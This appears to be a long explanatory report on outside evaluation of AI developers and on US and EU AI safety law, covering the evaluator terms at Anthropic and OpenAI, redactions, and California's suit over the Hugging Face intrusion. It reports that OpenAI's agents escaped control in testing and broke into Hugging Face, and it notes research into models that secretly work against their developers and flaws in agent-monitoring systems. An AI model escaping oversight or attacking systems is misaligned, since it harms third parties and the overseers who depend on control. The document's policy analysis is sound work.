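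At the end of the month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to independent evaluation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI says it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Neither description mentions giving evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so a company could comply with the accord while doing much less than Amodei and Altman had promised.

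In private, however, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators published as recently as 5 October, according to a Reuters report that The Indian Express carried as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator from working at two companies at once. By 8 October the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had moved on. Anthropic told Reuters that the story did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve the full text of reports.

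The account of those talks comes from two unnamed people, but the terms that followed are public and differ a good deal between the two companies.

### What the evaluators may see and publish

Anthropic gives outside evaluators one of three levels of access. At the lowest level, they investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has this level of access and is reviewing a chapter of an Anthropic risk report on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public. The highest level adds access like an employee's. In October 2026, only METR was at this level, and its team of six had company computers and office space.

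In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for specific projects. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive the people who build them, has the most detailed published terms. The table compares these terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about whether models secretly work against their developers |
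| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months |
| Staff they may interview | Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about a few subjects | Employees whom OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can suggest names |
| Internal systems and messages | Roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk staff use | Agreed models, code and data, but not Slack, the internal messaging system |
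| What the company may redact | Information in narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| What the evaluator may say about redactions | Whether they were justified, without revealing the content | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

At Anthropic, customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models are off limits. OpenAI may withhold material for technical or security reasons, or to protect intellectual property. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI agreed not to hide data merely because it made the company look bad.

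The rules on interviews could decide whether an evaluator hears about a problem like the chatbot test. OpenAI's terms require evaluators to involve the company before having a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and is not on the approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer with two test results therefore couldn't discuss them in any depth without the company knowing, and few people would come forward on those terms if their manager had ordered the rerun.

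If the engineer was on the list and told Apollo anyway, Apollo could publish the account only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, for example by finding both results in the test records. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could tell readers about the refusal and explain how it limited the findings. These rules protect OpenAI from rumours and mistakes and give readers some warning. But when Apollo knows of a problem only from conversation and OpenAI won't confirm it, the public gets only a vague statement about the refusal.

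The other three agreements are even narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledged that this covers less than METR had proposed. Transluce, which studies AI systems' behaviour, has about six weeks to judge how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It hopes to do a longer assessment in early 2027 that would include how test results affect release decisions. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

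Thezvi welcomes the projects but points out that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, the job Amodei had put first. Thezvi also noticed that OpenAI's announcement cited the White House accord but not Altman's promise of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack.

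OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list. The four projects are short pilots, so a second round with wider access would make this reply much more convincing.

### Who pays

METR does not take payment from the companies it assesses, but it does accept free computing. The investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 worth of credits that OpenAI supplied. Evaluators cannot spend credits like a fee, but they could not have analysed the records without them, so OpenAI still controlled something they needed.

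According to Stan Ventures, OpenAI has paid some of its outside testers in funding or subsidised computing, and says it never ties payment to favourable results. That policy removes the most obvious incentive to report good results, but an evaluator may still soften its findings to win the next contract. Pollution auditors in Gujarat had the same incentive, and they reported more honestly after plants could no longer choose and pay them.

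Anthropic says that independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Its arrangement with Accenture, a consulting firm, will test how strictly it applies this standard. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so a critical report could hurt its sales. Anthropic acknowledged that no settled system existed for funding independent evaluation.

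The levels of access create a similar problem even when evaluators are unpaid. An evaluator at the lowest level needs Anthropic's approval both to publish and to move up. Anthropic says it keeps the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work and establish a working relationship. This is reasonable for a while, because new evaluators make mistakes. But an evaluator that hopes to move up has a reason to avoid conflict with the company, and Anthropic has not published a date or test that would end the approval requirement.

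### What evaluators have found

METR's reviews of Anthropic show that outsiders can improve a company's account of its own risks. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic relied partly on a small survey of how its staff used the model, and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR judged the risk to be low because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests. It expected Anthropic to revise the report.

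A second case concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was making the work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two differed. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that it seemed plausible the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was defensible, but it was more reassuring than the private one.

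In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator who saw only the public report would have had much less reason to think so.

Outsiders have also found weaknesses in the systems that both companies use to monitor their AI agents. METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, in a pilot of embedded evaluation. The two had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but OpenAI had them escorted on site and did not let them take its devices out of the building. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that OpenAI received a 61-page report while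 the public received a broad summary. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood have not checked the fixes.

They had also agreed that OpenAI could redact the summary and that they could not independently disclose what it had redacted. Readers of that summary cannot tell whether anything was removed. When METR can announce a redaction, readers know that something is missing and the company has to defend removing it. METR and Redwood said they expected more openness in future evaluations, and the published terms of the autumn agreements allow evaluators to discuss redactions.

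### The redactions in METR's November report

For METR's largest published study of a company, its staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they said they would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

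METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely share its main conclusions and included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outside scientists might have read it differently.

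Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could help other developers go faster, worsening the risks that worried METR. He said the study began before the embedded programme and was separate from it.

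His argument is plausible, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would make the same argument. Outside readers cannot tell which motive is behind it. METR can, because it saw the material, so its right to say whether a redaction was justified is most valuable in cases like this. A second evaluator with the same access could also check METR's interpretation without publishing any secrets.

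### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei's essay cited bank supervision as a precedent for his proposal, and Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported. The physical arrangement is similar, but American bank examiners work for public agencies and have the legal power to demand records. The bank cannot replace them with examiners it prefers, and their agency can order the bank to change what it does.

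SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to check Anthropic, because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. A month later, Anthropic published METR's terms, which were stronger than a critic might have feared, since Anthropic gave up any veto over publication. But the central point about authority still holds. If METR found that Anthropic had broken its own policy, it could tell the public but, unlike a bank examiner's agency, could not force compliance.

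Bank examiners also keep their reports confidential, but their agency can act on a finding without making it public. METR has no agency behind it, so it depends on journalists, investors, employees and governments reading what it publishes. Redactions therefore weaken METR's oversight much more than confidentiality weakens a bank examiner's.

The security consultant Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners who rotate, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." METR's study of research speed took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 27 weeks of one person's time. Six people working 46 weeks a year have 276 weeks between them, enough for roughly ten studies of that size. Ten careful studies a year would be useful, but they could not cover every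 model, incident and safety commitment.

Examiners who rotate are less likely to grow close to the people they examine. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify many of METR's staff from assessing Anthropic.

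Research on other industries gives some support to this worry. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision of banks. He concluded in 2009 that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks. In a 2016 study of audits at factories that supply global companies, Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill found that auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before. The factory study is the stronger evidence that familiarity makes inspectors more lenient, because it covered thousands of audits, while Beim relied largely on interviews with supervisors.

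Close supervision can still work. In 2020 Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, economists then at the New York Fed, compared banks that received more attention from supervisors with similar banks that received less. The closely watched banks held less risky loans and had steadier earnings, without growing more slowly or making less profit. Together these studies suggest keeping evaluators inside the company but rotating the individuals regularly.

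This would be harder for AI companies than it is for banks, because few people can assess the most advanced models and newcomers need time to learn how a company works. Reuters reported that AI companies had discussed barring evaluators from working at two of them at once, which would make each evaluator depend more on a single company. As an easier first step, evaluators could publish their staff's personal and financial ties to each company they assess.

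### Secrecy and missing standards

Even a fully independent evaluator would have trouble saying whether a company had passed, because there is no agreed standard for passing. An accountant can compare a company's books with accounting rules, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no comparable rules exist for the risk of losing control of AI. There are no settled ways to measure whether a system would try to undermine human control, and companies' claims on the subject are too vague to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce evidence as scientists do and to publish as much of it as possible.

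Cotra, who took part in the Hugging Face investigation, gives three reasons for publishing evidence along with conclusions. Companies mostly learn from one another's public documents, because sharing details privately with competitors is legally and socially difficult. Publication lets scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from moving fast, join the debate. It also lets people judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to hire a friendly one. She acknowledges that her own team's published methods left out its code and the instructions it gave to AI analysts.

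The companies' concern about secrets conflicts with her first reason. Publishing details of how one company monitors its models could help every other company do the same, but publishing details of how it trains them could help rivals build dangerous systems faster. McCandlish's argument is strongest for facts about training and much weaker for facts about whether a company ran a test, how many times it ran it and whether managers acted on the result. In the chatbot case, an evaluator could publish both failure rates and the number of attempts without helping anyone build a better chatbot.

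Confidentiality clauses can nevertheless cover such facts. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such a clause lets the company decide that an embarrassing test result is confidential. Companies would find it harder to apply a definition too broadly if it were based on the harm from publication rather than on whether the information is already public. Anthropic's narrow categories come closer to a harm-based definition than OpenAI's right to redact confidential information, although they still barred discussion of model architecture, the subject of OpenAI's dispute with the researchers it dismissed in October.

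Anthropic wrote in September that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and OpenAI told its critics the same in November. On 14 October, METR had proposed, as a starting point, that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Reuters reported the proposal in a story that NDTV carried as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. A company could adopt any of these measures without new research. The two companies differ most clearly on private interviews.

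## Laws, lawsuits and what they have enforced

Outside evaluators can publish what they find, but only a government or a court can fine a company or order it to change. Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, and the European Union has begun to apply its own. The American laws mostly require companies to write, publish and follow their own safety rules. California's suit against OpenAI is the most direct legal challenge so far to how a company tests its models. It relies on much older laws, and no court has ruled on it.

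| Law | Who must act | Who checks | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | The Attorney General, with reports going to the Office of Emergency Services | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers, with the same revenue threshold | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the Attorney General | From January 2027 |
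| Illinois, SB 315 | Large developers of the most advanced models | An independent auditor, every year | From January 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| European Union, AI Act and code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | The European Commission's AI Office | Duties since August 2025, fines possible from August 2026 |

### What California requires

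The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. The model must have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaped control. The definition doesn't cover bias or privacy, so the act gives responsible AI staff little to use in an argument with a product manager.

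A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to explain how the company sets its danger thresholds, reviews safeguards before a launch decision, uses outside assessors and makes sure staff follow the rules. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must send summaries of the risks from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, but the public does not see them.

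Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security. They must describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of information they removed and why. They must also keep the full version for five years, so a court could check a redaction later.

Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in that much in about 18 hours. By Becker's arithmetic, even if detection were certain, the penalty would deter only violations worth less than $1 million to the company. An earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the reduction among several late changes, which also removed internal risk assessments from public view.

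In the invented chatbot case, SB 53 would help only in some circumstances. If the test concerned weapons and the published framework contained the 1 per cent limit, launching after a genuine failure would breach the act. But if the framework did not fix the number of attempts, the manager could argue that the rerun was the proper test. The company would be at greater legal risk if its published summary gave the 0.5 per cent result and left out the 4.9 per cent one. That could be a misleading statement, although the act exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The state would probably not learn of the first result unless somebody reported it, since the act gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect test records.

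### Which employees the law protects

The engineer could be that person. Under SB 53, a developer may not silence or punish a covered employee who reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who reported a monthly update. Officers and directors see the reports at least once a quarter, except for anyone accused in them. A quarterly review would come too late for a launch in seven days, so the engineer would do better to go to the Attorney General.

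An employee who sues only has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. These rules could decide a dispute like the one over OpenAI's three dismissed researchers. But the act would protect the researchers only for warnings they gave to the people it names, who do not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR.

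The whistleblower protections cover employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic, would probably not have qualified. Other employees still have California's general protection for reporting violations of the law. According to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, early drafts covered contractors, board members and every employee, and contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. Removing contractors probably leaves out many of the people who label data and test models by hand.

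A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would protect contractors as well as employees nationwide, and would cover reports of serious security weaknesses even if the company had broken no law. Neither chamber of Congress had voted on it by the end of 2025.

### New York and Illinois

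New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a narrower version in March 2026. The second version cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California.

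New York's main addition is a regulator that can write detailed rules. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes broad rulemaking and enforcement powers for the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. If companies began rewording their frameworks to avoid a duty, the department might be able to respond without waiting for the legislature. It has not yet shown how it will use these powers.

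Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York have no such requirement. The audits start in January 2028, a year after the duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers take effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

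An auditor that the developer hires has the same reason to be lenient as the auditors that Gujarat's factories chose and paid before Duflo and colleagues changed the system. The audits also check whether companies comply with their own frameworks, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. An auditor could therefore report that a company had skipped a test it promised to run, but a company that had promised very little could pass easily.

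### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that sell models in the EU, wherever they are based. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that gives developers of general-purpose models one way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter applies to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

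The code is more specific than the American laws about how a company should organise its oversight. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its internal governance but does not prescribe its form. The code requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring the managers, and giving assurance that the process works. This is close to the three lines model with the board above it. Signatories also promise to give the people in these roles enough money, staff and information, to tell staff about the whistleblowing policy every year, and not to retaliate against those who use it. They must generally bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

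The code is not a law, so a company that breaks a promise in it faces a penalty only if it has also breached the Act. The maximum fine for these models is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, that is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which no embedded evaluator can do. Under the Act's timetable, it could start using these powers in August 2026, so there is little record of their use yet.

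### Federal attempts to override the states

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to win in court or Congress would have to pass a law to override state laws. In September 2026, the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI.

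SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and it allows the state to accept compliance with an equally strict federal rule on reporting incidents.

xAI has sued on constitutional grounds to block a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Bahrad Sokhansanj, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the company calls this forced speech and a taking of its trade secrets, and that the same arguments could threaten other transparency laws. OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries instead of suing. If xAI won, companies could next challenge requirements to publish frameworks and risk reports, though a court might treat information about public danger differently from information about training data.

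### The incident that SB 53 missed

The first serious test of SB 53 came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told state lawmakers on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, according to Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack injured nobody. Deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

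The legislature had narrowed these categories late in the process, limiting some of them to incidents that cause actual harm. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the act. The state will not publish its first summary of incident reports before January 2027, and the summary will not name companies. Until then, the public has very little information with which to judge compliance.

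SB 53 replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Its author, Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the attack. That is plausible, but he is defending his own bill, and audits might not have found the flaw in the test environment.

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047. In August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Having just suffered a public failure, OpenAI has reason to want its rivals to bear the same costs, but the change could still be a good one.

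### California's suit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in September. On 16 November 2026 he sued the company and its parent foundation in San Francisco, bringing two claims under general state law rather than an AI statute. One is under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other is for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a whole community.

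In its first claim, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. In such cases California courts ask whether a statement was likely to deceive the public, and the state does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. The old law is stricter on this point than SB 53, which exempts statements made in good faith. On the nuisance claim, the court must weigh the danger to everyone with a computer on the internet against the social value of the testing.

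In its complaint, the state also alleges that the attack was predictable and blames a company culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. To prove the claim about priorities, the state will need records or testimony showing that managers knew of the danger and chose speed, because missed warnings could equally come from poor monitoring by people who cared about safety.

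OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta described the attack as one of "80 known incidents". International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor. The state says it cannot tell, because OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and answered the subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. Using a company's own count against it is risky, since a developer that monitors its agents badly would have fewer incidents to report.

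Bonta wants a court order that would change how OpenAI develops and tests models. He also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay up to $2,500 per defendant for each violation. The total depends on what counts as a violation. Counting 80 incidents against two defendants would bring the maximum to $400,000, while counting a million misled users would bring it to $2.5 billion per defendant. The court order probably matters more than the money, because it could set testing rules that OpenAI would have to follow even when a rival was ahead.

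OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI developers had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. His first point somewhat weakens the allegation about culture. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents, so a fault particular to OpenAI cannot be the whole explanation, though all three companies could be under pressure to move fast. The point does not address the claim that OpenAI's public statements were misleading, which depends on what OpenAI said and knew.

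No court has ruled on any of this. If the case goes ahead, the state could demand the records showing what staff reported before the attack, when they reported it and who decided to continue. The investigators OpenAI invited had agreed not to examine those questions.

### Other cases under consumer law

The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida sued in June 2026, and its attorney general also claims that OpenAI put speed to market before user safety and disregarded warnings from experts inside and outside the company.

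The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios reported that the commission had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The commission is gathering information and has not accused either company of breaking the law.

Such laws can lead to large penalties. In March 2026, Meta lost a case brought by New Mexico under the state's Unfair Practices Act and was penalized $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms, according to Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence*. The state had filed the suit in December 2023. Major AI models come out every few months, so if a case against an AI company took two years, the company would probably have replaced the system several times before the judgment.

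### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City has required AI audits for longer than any of these states. Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to choose between candidates for jobs or promotions. Within the year before an employer uses such a tool, an independent auditor must compare how often it favours people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer must post a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. Fines start at $500 and rise to $1,500 per violation.

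In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright, J. Nathan Matias and colleagues sent 155 students to look for audit reports and notices to candidates as a job seeker would. The students checked 391 employers and found 18 reports and 13 notices. These counts don't show how many employers obeyed the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer that posts nothing might be breaking the law, might use no such tool, or might have decided that its tool does not count. The researchers called this "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell which is true.

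The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement ineffective in December 2025. Braidwood (2026), who runs the compliance company GLACIS, notes that the city's helpline misrouted 75 per cent of calls about automated hiring tools. The Comptroller's staff re-examined 32 companies that the city had reviewed and found at least 17 possible cases of non-compliance, where the city had found one. The city had received only two complaints in two years, which is unsurprising because candidates often do not know that software rejected them.

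The laws on advanced AI avoid part of this problem because few companies earn over $500 million and train models of this size, so a regulator can identify them without asking them to classify themselves. But developers still judge whether an incident is serious enough to report. A chatbot company could conclude, honestly or not, that its problem fell just below the threshold, and never report it. New York City's experience suggests that someone has to look for violations without waiting for a complaint.

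### Binding rivals or producing paperwork

The main argument for legal duties is that they can bind competitors at the same time. Senator Scott Wiener's office presented SB 53 as a way to turn companies' voluntary promises into "a level playing field". The race model of Armstrong and colleagues supports this argument. With two teams, and μ and e both set to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If a law made both choose 0.8, the chance of disaster would fall to 20 per cent. Both teams would prefer this because each would still win half the time, and its chance of building a working AI would rise from 25 to 40 per cent.

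A law could help even if it applied to only one team. If one team has to stay at 0.8 and its rival knows this, the rival does best by choosing about 0.69, and the chance of disaster is about 27 per cent. A voluntary promise has this effect only while the rival believes it, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause after less than three years. A law would also spare companies the worry that an agreement among themselves might break antitrust law.

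The state laws do not set a minimum like the 0.8 in this example. Each company writes its own framework and can later weaken it if it publishes the change and a justification. SB 53 makes a promise harder to break secretly, but it does little to stop a race in which every company promises less. It may encourage vague promises, because a company can be fined for breaking a precise one. OpenAI's framework for complying with the law already promises less than its Preparedness Framework. A real minimum would be much harder to set without an agreed standard for a passing result.

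Opponents of detailed rules warn that the state could get them wrong and then be stuck with them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, says that acting early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. It supports first requiring companies to disclose evidence that later laws can use. Several of its contributors have since changed jobs, including one writer who went to Anthropic and one adviser who went to OpenAI. The approach also suits companies that would rather disclose than obey fixed limits. The argument is still reasonable while nobody knows how to measure the main risks.

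SB 53's definition of an incident became too narrow within a year. Correcting it takes an amendment, and the act already requires yearly advice on whether its definitions of a frontier model and developer need updating. New York may be able to act faster through its rulemaking power. Neither approach would help with the paperwork problem unless someone also checked what companies did, and the first mandatory audits of these developers are more than a year away.

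On 4 September 2026 Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, who wrote the three state laws, asked the leading companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with independent verification, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They said AI was likely to advance faster than governments could respond, but that the pact should not replace government action.
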